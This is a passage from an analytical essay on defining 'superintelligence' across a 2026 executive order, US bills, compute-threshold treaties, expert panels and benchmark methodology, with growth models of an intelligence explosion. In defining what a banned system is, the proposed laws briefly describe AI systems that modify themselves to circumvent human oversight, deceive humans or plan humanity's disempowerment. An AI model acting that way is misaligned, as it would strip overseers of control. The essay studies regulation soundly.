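Microsoft also uses the word more loosely. Moon (2026), in the Korean news report *SI Instead of AI*, counted eight uses of "SI", for "super intelligence", in the company's letter to shareholders, which described Microsoft as entering an SI era. Such usage has spread since President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with the term. SpaceX now has a Super Intelligence segment that rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips*). Meta, however, adopted the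 word more than a year before the order.

David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objects that superintelligence already means something else. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* quotes his view that it refers to vastly superhuman AI, which would be very hard or impossible to control. He assumes that the word had a clear meaning worth protecting, so someone who agrees with Kelly that "smarter than humans" is meaningless can't also complain that Meta has blurred it.

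When companies use "superintelligence" loosely, the word alone becomes less informative, though careful definitions of it are no less careful. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* urges readers to expect evidence before they accept the new label. Adding "personal" or "humanist" to the word doesn't specify what that evidence would be.

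## Definitions in orders, bills and draft treaties

A legal definition has to be one that people can apply to actual cases, whereas a philosophical definition can be useful even if nobody can apply it. If a law bans superintelligence, a developer needs to know whether a training run is legal before paying for it, when there is no system to test yet. An official, probably with less technical knowledge than the developer, has to decide whether the ban applies, and the developer may then challenge that decision in court.

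The company also holds most of the evidence. It knows how it trained the system and what happened in internal tests, and it has an interest in choosing tests that make the system look weak. So a law that defines superintelligence also needs other provisions, such as a duty to hand over records and a rule about who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the law carries a prison sentence, US courts can strike it down for being too vague to give fair warning of what it forbids.

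A speed limit works well by these standards. Its purpose is to prevent dangerous driving, but it restricts speed, which a driver can check on a speedometer before breaking the law and a police officer can also measure.

### The executive order of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", the order that renamed AI "super intelligence" for federal agencies. It applies only as far as the law allows, and existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep the old wording. Before signing, Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

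The full text, which Hindustan Times published, gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that a federal statute gives "artificial intelligence". That definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter meets this definition because it predicts which messages are junk.

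An official could apply this definition to a system that exists only as a plan, and few AI companies could deny that their products make predictions. But it doesn't require a system to outperform humans at anything, let alone by a set margin. Because the definition refers to human-defined objectives, it might also exclude a system that chose its own goals, which many people would consider the most worrying kind of superintelligence.

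Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* predicts that the order's first effects will be mainly administrative, because it doesn't change which technologies federal law covers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, now calls its 2017 AI topic page *Super intelligence*. Trump has since said the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

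The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a statutory definition. He had to assess whether it should change or replace the existing definition of AI, and suggest amendments to other laws. As of 4 December, there appear to be no press reports that he had submitted a proposal, and no public text. The proposal goes to the President, so it could exist unpublished.

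The instructions make a demanding threshold unlikely, because the new definition must reflect the capabilities described at the start of the order. In that description, AI systems "amplify human ingenuity" and open up new kinds of creativity, neither of which requires a system to outperform people.

New wording could still have large effects, because many federal contracts and grant rules use the existing statutory definition of AI. Mondaq suggests that the proposal could also try to override state AI laws. Even under the present order, a supplier that promised a federal agency in a carelessly written contract that its product contained no "super intelligence" might have promised that the product contained no AI.

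### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Exactly a year before the order, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress. It defines "artificial superintelligence" by three characteristics, all of which a system must have:

- It lets a device or program pursue broad objectives on its own, working effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments".
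- It lets a device or program "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "most domains or tasks".
- It can give a device or software the potential to modify or enhance itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses unprecedented risks to humanity.

A system also qualifies if someone could "easily" modify it to have all three. Otherwise, a company could remove the software that lets a model act by itself, sell the model as an ordinary chatbot and leave customers to put the software back. The bill doesn't specify how easy the modification must be, or for whom, although a change that takes a specialist an afternoon may be impossible for most users.

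Under "match or exceed", a system only has to equal people, and the bill doesn't specify which people. A system as good as a typical adult at most tasks could therefore count as an artificial superintelligence if it also met the other two conditions. Google DeepMind's 2026 report would call a system that capable an AGI.

Whether a system can do "most domains or tasks" may depend on which are counted. Suppose an examiner recognises ten domains, four with 200 tasks each and six with 20 each. A system that matches people at every task in the six small domains, and at none in the other four, succeeds in 60% of the domains but only 120 of the 920 tasks, or 13%. The government would want to count domains and the developer would want to count tasks, but the word "or" favours the government because it suggests that a majority of either is enough.

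The third characteristic is also easy to dispute. A system need only have the potential for changes that could plausibly get around human control, which might describe any model that can write training code. The mention of risks to humanity could be an explanation or a further condition. If it is a condition, a developer could argue that even a highly capable system is not a superintelligence because it is well controlled.

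This vagueness does limited harm, because no penalty in the bill depends on the definition. Developers of systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Those who didn't comply could not deploy their systems, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

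The department would assess whether the tested systems could approach superintelligence, and prepare options for the government, including nationalisation, in case a superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It is sensible to leave that assessment to the department, since a company can check whether it has crossed the computing threshold without defining superintelligence.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no further action as of June 2026. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse.

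### A ban with prison sentences

The definition matters far more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

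*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The first route is much easier to meet than the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. It doesn't require autonomy or self-modification, and a broad range of tasks could be far fewer than most tasks. But The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bill's definition as AI that "surpasses" human cognitive abilities across most fields. A system that only matches people would be illegal under the summary but legal under that description. The difference between "match" and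 "surpass" matters because a developer could go to prison for 20 years. The summary predates the bill's introduction, so the sponsors may have tightened the wording.

The second route comes closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test it directly. An official would have to draw conclusions from smaller tests, such as whether a system can break into a simulated network undetected. The developer could reply that passing such a test doesn't show the system could overthrow a government.

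The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Testers can look for these abilities during development, which provides the early warning a ban needs. But the characteristics also cover systems far short of superintelligence, since even a program that bluffs well at poker can deceive humans. Unless the final rules set a minimum for each characteristic, the precursor ban could make the definition of superintelligence almost irrelevant.

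Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, which suggests he doesn't intend such a broad reading. The bill's prospects have improved since then because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the party still lacks the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. This bill too will lapse in January if it hasn't passed.

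### Limits on computing power

Drafters can avoid having to test an AI's abilities by limiting the computing power that developers use to train it. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, took this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft would prohibit training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than $10^{23}$. It would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

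| Text | Training limit, in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | $10^{24}$ | Training is prohibited |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | The law presumes "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties |
| Casar's House bill | $10^{25}$, adjusted yearly | Development pauses until a new department has set safety rules |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | $10^{26}$ | The developer must join the testing programme |

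The EU AI Act doesn't define superintelligence, and the UK has no comparable statute. The EU Act presumes that a model above the limit poses a systemic risk. The developer can dispute this, but it has to provide the arguments.

The main advantage of a computing limit is that a developer can check it before training begins. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

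where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 100 billion values and 10 trillion tokens would need about $6\times10^{24}$ operations. MIRI's draft would prohibit that run, but it would fall below the other three limits.

Inspectors can also estimate a data centre's computing capacity by counting its chips, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is better than people at philosophy. Suppose an advanced chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second. One chip would take about 79 years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, sixteen would take about five years, and a thousand would take about a month.

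However, better training methods gradually weaken the limit. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a limit of $L$ will, after $t$ years, allow as much ability as

$$L_{\text{effective}}=L\times g^t$$

allows today. With $g=3$, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of past progress in language models, $10^{24}$ operations in three years' time would be worth $2.7\times10^{25}$ now. After a little over four years they would be worth $10^{26}$.

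Legislators can respond by lowering the limit. To keep pace with threefold annual progress, the department in Casar's bill would have to cut its threshold from $10^{25}$ to about $3.3\times10^{24}$ after one year and $1.1\times10^{24}$ after two. The bill lets the department's head do this every year. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary can only propose a new definition, which Congress must approve by joint resolution. That protects companies from sudden changes, but the threshold could be badly out of date by the time Congress acts.

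Repeated cuts to the computing limit would eventually restrict small companies and university laboratories. MIRI's ban on research is meant to slow the progress itself, but it requires the kind of judgement that the computing limit avoided. A method for training weather models with less computing power might work just as well for language models, and an official would have to decide whether publishing it advances AI towards superintelligence.

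A limit on training compute also misses improvements that come from letting a finished model reason for longer, and it covers large systems that are good at only one thing. So it is better suited to triggering precautions than to identifying superintelligence.

### A panel of experts

A contract can instead leave the decision to experts. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added an expert panel to their agreement to verify any declaration of AGI. Their announcement didn't name the panel's members or specify what evidence they would need.

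Companies often settle disputes this way because they can't foresee every case when they sign a contract. Experts can consider evidence nobody anticipated, and the losing side is less likely to challenge a procedure it accepted beforehand. But a developer can't ask a panel to examine a system it hasn't built, and two panels might reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

The arrangement depended on the companies' incentives. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the declaration checked. Under a ban on superintelligence, a developer would have a strong reason not to declare it, so a regulator's panel would need the power to start an investigation without waiting for a declaration.

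The panel lost its most important job in April 2026, when the companies stopped tying the payments to technological milestones. It is unclear whether any other part of the partnership still depends on the panel's verdict.

### One model under each text

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is a convenient test case because METR's 12-hour estimate is some evidence of how long it can work by itself. Newer models are more capable, so they probably pass any test of ability that Opus 4.6 passes.

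| Text | Verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Executive order | It is "Super Intelligence" |
| Hawley–Blumenthal definition | Not an artificial superintelligence, on METR's evidence |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Probably an artificial superintelligence, if the standard is an ordinary adult |
| MIRI's limit | Almost certainly above it |
| EU limit, and the limit in Casar's House bill | Probably above them |
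| Hawley–Blumenthal limit | Unknown |
| Microsoft–OpenAI panel | No verdict, because the agreement covers only OpenAI's claims |

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition requires all three characteristics, and Opus 4.6 falls short because success on METR's well-defined tasks doesn't show that a model can work effectively for long periods in open-ended environments. A newer model might well meet that condition, and people would then argue about which humans it has to match.

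The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't require a system to work independently for long periods. Opus 4.6 can write code, translate and explain legal documents at least as well as most adults, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range of tasks. Anthropic's lawyers would answer that "human" performance means that of programmers, translators and lawyers.

The verdicts on computing power are uncertain because Anthropic doesn't publish how much it used to train Opus 4.6. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train. Opus 4.6 probably took more, but outsiders can't tell whether it took more than $10^{26}$. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could find out by demanding the training records.

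## Which humans, with what tools, and by what margin

Whether Sanders and Casar's ban would cover Claude Opus 4.6 depends largely on whether "human" means an ordinary adult or a trained professional. Most definitions of superintelligence require an AI to outperform a much stronger opponent than either.

| Comparator | Where it appears | How testers could get a human result |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI | Test a random sample |
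| Best individual | Bostrom's 1998 definition, the AI Futures Project's ASI | Find the best person at each task |
| One research team | Altman's August 2025 answer | Take up the team's time for months or years |
| A whole research field or large company | Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI | Estimate what it would achieve |
| People using AI | OpenAI's April 2026 definition | Choose an AI, then test people who have it |

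How much harder a group is to beat than its best member depends on the problem. Suppose each expert has a 1% chance of cracking a certain kind of puzzle in a month, and everyone can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of $n$ experts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n,$$

which is 63% for a hundred experts and over 99% for five hundred. A system that solves half of these puzzles would crush every individual and lose to the hundred.

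The calculation assumes that the experts fail for unrelated reasons. If they all learned the same mistaken method, adding more of them won't help much. And on a task that people can't easily divide, such as chess, a committee may do worse than its best member.

Genewein and colleagues address the committee problem in a footnote. They take the collective's performance to be the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. The standard for chess would therefore be at least the world champion's level of play, and the standard for designing an airliner would be the work of a very large team.

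### Google DeepMind's hypothetical experts

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts, a group they compare to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have ten years and only the technology and culture of 2010, including its textbooks and education. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to do better within one year.

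Genewein and colleagues set the standard this high partly to avoid arguing about what counts as one system. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it isn't obvious whether a million copies should be compared with one person or with a million. The question hardly matters if the system can outperform a whole research field.

Freezing the technology at 2010 stops the human standard from rising, provided that the experts couldn't build an ASI in their ten years. Genewein and colleagues judge that they couldn't, which seems right, since researchers who started from 2010 technology had only reached GPT-3 by 2020, even with better chips every year. But the wording leaves unclear whether the experts may improve their tools during the ten years, which would make them considerably stronger.

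The freeze also gives the machine an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. If both sides had to find a treatment for an inherited blood disease, a system trained on recent papers could draw on CRISPR, which scientists turned into a gene-editing tool in 2012, while the experts would have to invent it or find another way. A win for the machine would then be partly due to the scientists who developed the tool. Testers could choose problems that later discoveries don't help solve, or train the system only on text from before 2010, though that would probably make the system worse.

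Since nobody can assemble the experts, the nearest substitute is to compare a system with what real groups have achieved. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years, so a system that could do comparable work in one year would be a serious candidate for superintelligence. Finished projects make poor tests, though, because their results may be in the system's training data. Problems that specialists have failed to solve for decades avoid this. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent example, an AI proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in a finite time. But far fewer than 30,000 people work full-time on any one theorem, so proving it shows only that the system outperformed a smaller and less coordinated effort.

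### When people have nothing to add

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of humans helping. If $S$ is the score for general intelligence, $A$ the AI system and $H$ the humans, the condition is

$$S(A+H)-S(A)\approx 0.$$

A system can outperform people and still fail this requirement. Suppose it completes 90 of 100 tasks and people working without it complete 60. If the people can spot its ten failures and fix eight of them, the combined score is 98, so the people are still useful and the system doesn't qualify.

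Genewein and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting this version. It sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, because people who use AI well might keep adding something long after the AI had outperformed any group working without it. It also makes it easy to conclude, wrongly, that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find useful and worthwhile.

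The second reason is mainly an objection to the name, and calling the condition "no gain from human help" would largely remove the misunderstanding. The first reason is more serious, but it has to be weighed against the practical advantage that testers can run this comparison with people who exist, instead of guessing what anybody would have done in 2010. They give some tasks to the system alone and similar tasks to the system with human helpers. They still have to decide how many helpers to recruit and how long to train them, since a badly trained group might add nothing to even a mediocre system.

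Experiments with today's chatbots usually measure how much the AI helps people, rather than how much people help the AI. In *ChatBench* (2025), online workers answered questions alone and then with an AI chatbot. In a pilot, 66 answers went from wrong to right when the worker had the chatbot, and the chatbot had given 63 of those right answers, so the workers' improvement came almost entirely from the AI. Testing whether people are redundant would require counting how often they correct the AI's wrong answers and subtracting how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones.

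OpenAI's standard, which compares a system with people assisted by AI, has a related problem. If those people can use the system itself, they can tie with it by copying its output. The system can therefore win only if they are given a weaker AI, and the result then depends on how much weaker that AI is.

### How the time limit can reverse the result

The time allowed can matter as much as the choice of people. The clearest evidence is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research engineering tasks that Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024. One task is to make a training script run faster without changing its output. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. About 82% of the attempts made measurable progress, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution written by a human.

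Wijk and colleagues then compared the experts with AI agents built on the leading models of the time.

| Time per task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helps most when time is short. The experts also probably spent much of the first two hours getting to know the problem. After that they kept improving, while the agents gained less from extra time. The agents would therefore have counted as superhuman at this work under a definition based on two-hour tasks, but as clearly worse than human under one based on 32-hour tasks.

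Each side could divide the 32 hours into separate attempts and keep the best result, so the human figure is the best of four eight-hour attempts rather than the result of one expert working for most of a week. This rewards luck as well as skill. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding an excellent solution in any one attempt, its chance of finding one in sixteen attempts is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. Making sixteen attempts is fair if the agent can measure which result is best. It would be much less useful for choosing a research topic, where it may take years to find out which choice was right.

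Later models score far higher. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives an average of 1.27 for that model in its Deep Think mode, which spends longer reasoning, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 1 matches the human-written reference solution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains the company's method. The company left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, and gave the model sixteen two-hour attempts at each of the others. It counted the best attempt on four of the five remaining tasks. On the fifth it used the average, because the model couldn't see its own scores and so couldn't have picked out its best attempt.

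A score of 1.27 is not quite enough to conclude that the 32-hour result has reversed, because the reference solution is one fixed piece of work, whereas the 2024 comparison used the best of several experts' attempts. If 24% of attempts reach the reference standard, and attempts are independent and equally hard, the chance that at least one of four reaches it is about 67%. The best of four experts' attempts would therefore often score 1 or more, and the model might be ahead of it or behind.

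Google DeepMind also does not treat the score as evidence that AI can replace its researchers. The card puts Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold for a level described in an earlier Google DeepMind report. At that level, a model could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The company thinks RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what such researchers do. These figures are from February, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, so the best score today is probably higher.

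For superintelligence, the 2024 finding that extra time favoured people matters more than the scores, which are out of date. Genewein and colleagues' definition gives people ten years, so beating experts on two-hour tasks is weak evidence that a system would meet it.

### A reliable lead or a large one

Once the humans and the time limit are fixed, somebody has to decide how big a lead is enough. The size of the lead can depend heavily on how it is measured, as one RE-Bench task shows. The task was to speed up a script that initially took 300 seconds to run. The human reference solution cut this to 94 seconds, and Google DeepMind's model cut it to 47. The company describes this as double the human baseline score, and the model's script is twice as fast. But the human solution saved 206 seconds and the model's saved 253, which is only 23% more. Both descriptions are accurate, but the model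 would meet a required lead of 50% only if the lead were measured by speed rather than time saved.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* divides a system's average lead over experts by the standard error and sets a threshold for the result, such as 2, instead of requiring a lead of fixed size. The lead a system needs therefore shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The example below assumes that the gap between system and experts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale.

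| Tasks in the family | Result for a 1-point lead | Lead needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 8.9 points |
| 25 | 0.5 | 4 points |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1 point |
| 2,500 | 5.0 | 0.4 points |

The smallest family the scale allows is five. With enough tasks, even a 0.4-point lead passes, but almost nobody uses "superintelligence" to mean "slightly but reliably better".

A minimum lead, which would fix this, can go straight into the formula. If $d$ is the measured lead, $s$ its standard deviation across tasks, $n$ the number of tasks and $\delta$ the smallest lead that counts, the condition becomes

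$$\frac{d-\delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}\ge 2.$$

With $\delta$ set at 5 points, a system with a 1-point lead fails however many tasks it attempts, while one with an 8-point lead passes once there are 45 tasks. Extra tasks now make the verdict more certain without making the standard easier, though the choice of 5 points still has to be justified.

The scale is also much stricter than it looks because the system has to pass in every family. Suppose there are 20 families and the system's true lead in each is just big enough to give an average value of 2. The measured value in each family will exceed 2 about half the time, so if the families are independent, the system will pass all 20 about once in a million attempts. Adding more families makes even a system that really is ahead in all of them more likely to fail at least one by chance.

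The choice of opponents also leaves a loophole. They can be teams of vetted experts or, according to a parenthetical, the best available automated systems, so a system might count as superintelligent by beating another program without ever being compared with people. That would be reasonable in chess, where programs are far better than people, but not in a field where the best program is still poor.

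Other definitions do specify the size of the margin. The AI Futures Project uses a twofold gap, but whether a system meets it depends on the scale used. Genewein and colleagues' factor of ten is easier to apply because it concerns time, which has an agreed scale. It works only if testers can tell when both sides have solved the problem equally well, which is easier for a proof than for a peace plan.

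### Recruiting and equipping the humans

A poorly designed human baseline can make a mediocre system look superhuman. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It also recommends giving them the same instructions, examples and tools as the AI, and having them answer in the same format.

Random sampling is a sensible way to find the median, but a poor way to find the best person. A random sample of 1,000 adults has less than a 10% chance of including anyone from the top one in 10,000 at a given task. To have a 95% chance, testers would need about 30,000 people. For definitions based on the best human, it makes more sense to recruit champions directly, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with debaters. But not every skill has a championship. Nobody knows who is best at calming an angry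 customer, so a test of that skill can only show that a system is better than the best person the testers recruited.

Human scores also depend on how hard people try. *ChatBench* ran one pilot without payment for correct answers and another with it. Average accuracy was higher with payment in 19 of 27 combinations of question set, AI model and way of answering. *ChatBench* describes the improvement as small and concludes that its results didn't depend much on payment. A coin would come up heads at least 19 times in 27 tosses about 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real, though the combinations overlap, which makes the evidence weaker than that figure suggests. Short quiz questions may also understate how much effort matters, because someone paid a flat fee has much more reason to give up on an eight-hour programming task than on a one-minute question.

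Equal access to tools is hard to arrange because the same tool can help one side much more than the other. If an AI and a person each get 5,000 documents and an hour, the AI can read everything and the person can't. Identical conditions are best for testing whether the AI is better at that exact exercise. To test who would do the job better in practice, each side should work in the way that suits it, so the person might get a week, a search engine and a colleague to check the work. The second arrangement looks less fair, but it is closer to what definitions of superintelligence mean, because they usually compare the AI with what people can achieve at all.

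Readers can judge these choices only if the testers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires testers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also requires the participants' results, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting format, adds a question about what limitations remain after testers try to make the two sides comparable.

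When there is no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires the testers to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and to offer another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts. Anyone who claimed that a system had outperformed tens of thousands of experts from 2010 would have to rely on such a substitute.

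## Whether superiority at AI research carries over to other fields

Defining superintelligence as superiority at AI research is attractive because a laboratory can compare an AI system with its own researchers, whereas nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts from 2010. But most people who use the word mean a system that is also better than people at medicine, law and diplomacy. The research definition fits that meaning only if superiority at AI research leads to superiority in those other fields.

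People give AI research this special place for different reasons:

- AI research already takes general ability, so a system that beat the best researchers would beat people at most other things too.
- A system that beat the best researchers would soon produce a successor with general ability.
- AI research is the most dangerous single ability, whatever else the system can do.

Defining superintelligence as superiority at AI research is correct as soon as a system qualifies if that research already requires general ability. If general ability only develops later, the definition depends on a forecast that could be wrong. The danger such a system poses is a good reason to watch for it, but not to call it superintelligent.

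### How much general ability does AI research take?

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research takes a broad set of abilities, which supports the idea that a superb AI researcher would already have general abilities. Researchers read papers, write code, weigh evidence and persuade colleagues. Whoever runs the laboratory also has to hire people and negotiate with suppliers.

However, a system needn't do the job the way people do. Human researchers who can test only ten ideas out of a thousand need good theories to choose which ten. A system that could test all thousand in small models, with little compute, might choose better without understanding any of them.

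Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, agree with Kokotajlo and Lifland that AI companies may well automate their research early, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and comes with unmatched data. Few other fields share all three advantages, which is a reason to doubt that success at AI research would show much about them. Even a broad version of the job leaves out many tasks, such as examining a patient or arranging a ceasefire.

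### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines would design still better ones, until human intelligence was far behind. His machine has every ability from the start, so he didn't have to explain how skill at research carries over to other fields. Anyone who defines superintelligence by AI research alone has to show that skill at designing machines would lead to later machines that are better than people at nearly everything.

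The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argues that human-level AI will arrive and lead to AI+, and then to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. The last step assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 25th successor is about eleven times as intelligent as the original, assuming that intelligence can be measured on a scale where such ratios are meaningful.

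Chalmers also restated the argument without that assumption. This version requires an ability, G, such that systems with more of it can build systems with even more. It also requires an ability that people care about, H, which rises if G rises enough. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate for G, and H could be skill at medicine or diplomacy. The link between G and H is the step from better research to broad superiority, and it needs its own evidence because G could grow enormously while H barely rose.

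### The growth model

Most of the mathematical work concerns G. Chan and colleagues use a model that is common in the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software and $E$ is the amount of research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up as effort increases. It is below 1 if additional researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software improves.

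Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more copies or more capable ones. In the model, $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for $\lambda = 0.6$.

| Effect of one doubling of software | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.75$ |
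|---|---|---|
| Twice the research effort multiplies the growth rate by | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Harder-to-find improvements multiply it by | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| The next doubling takes, relative to the last | 0.93 times as long | 1.11 times as long |
| The tenth doubling takes, relative to the first | 0.54 times as long | 2.5 times as long |

Progress speeds up in the first column and slows down in the second, although the two values of $\beta$ aren't far apart. Researchers usually report the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$, and progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1. It is 1.2 in the first column and 0.8 in the second.

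### Published estimates

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. Averaged over the subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

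But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. With the same ratio $r$ but a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

The value of 0.6 comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research group Forethought. They think progress would probably (about 60%) accelerate after full automation, and their median for $r$ is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because the estimate ignored improvements made after pretraining. They then lowered it to 1.2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips and for returns that worsen over time.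 Because these adjustments are so large, the final figure is largely a judgement.

Davidson and Houlden also account for better software supplying more thinking but no more chips for experiments. They replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of thinking in research, and their median for $\alpha$ is 0.5. This change alone would reverse the first column of the table, because with $\beta$ at 0.5, each doubling would take $2^{0.5-0.3}$, or 1.15, times as long as the last. Their own median for $r$ implies a $\beta$ of about 0.25, at which each doubling takes 97% as long as the last.

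Even slight acceleration could matter, because they expect full automation to initially make software progress about eight times faster. They give a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* had already concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing.

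### Would the growth last?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating until machines are far beyond people, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs much better evidence than anyone has offered. He points out that good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. Huge increases in computing power have also tended to bring much smaller gains in performance, which counts against Chalmers's assumption of proportionate returns.

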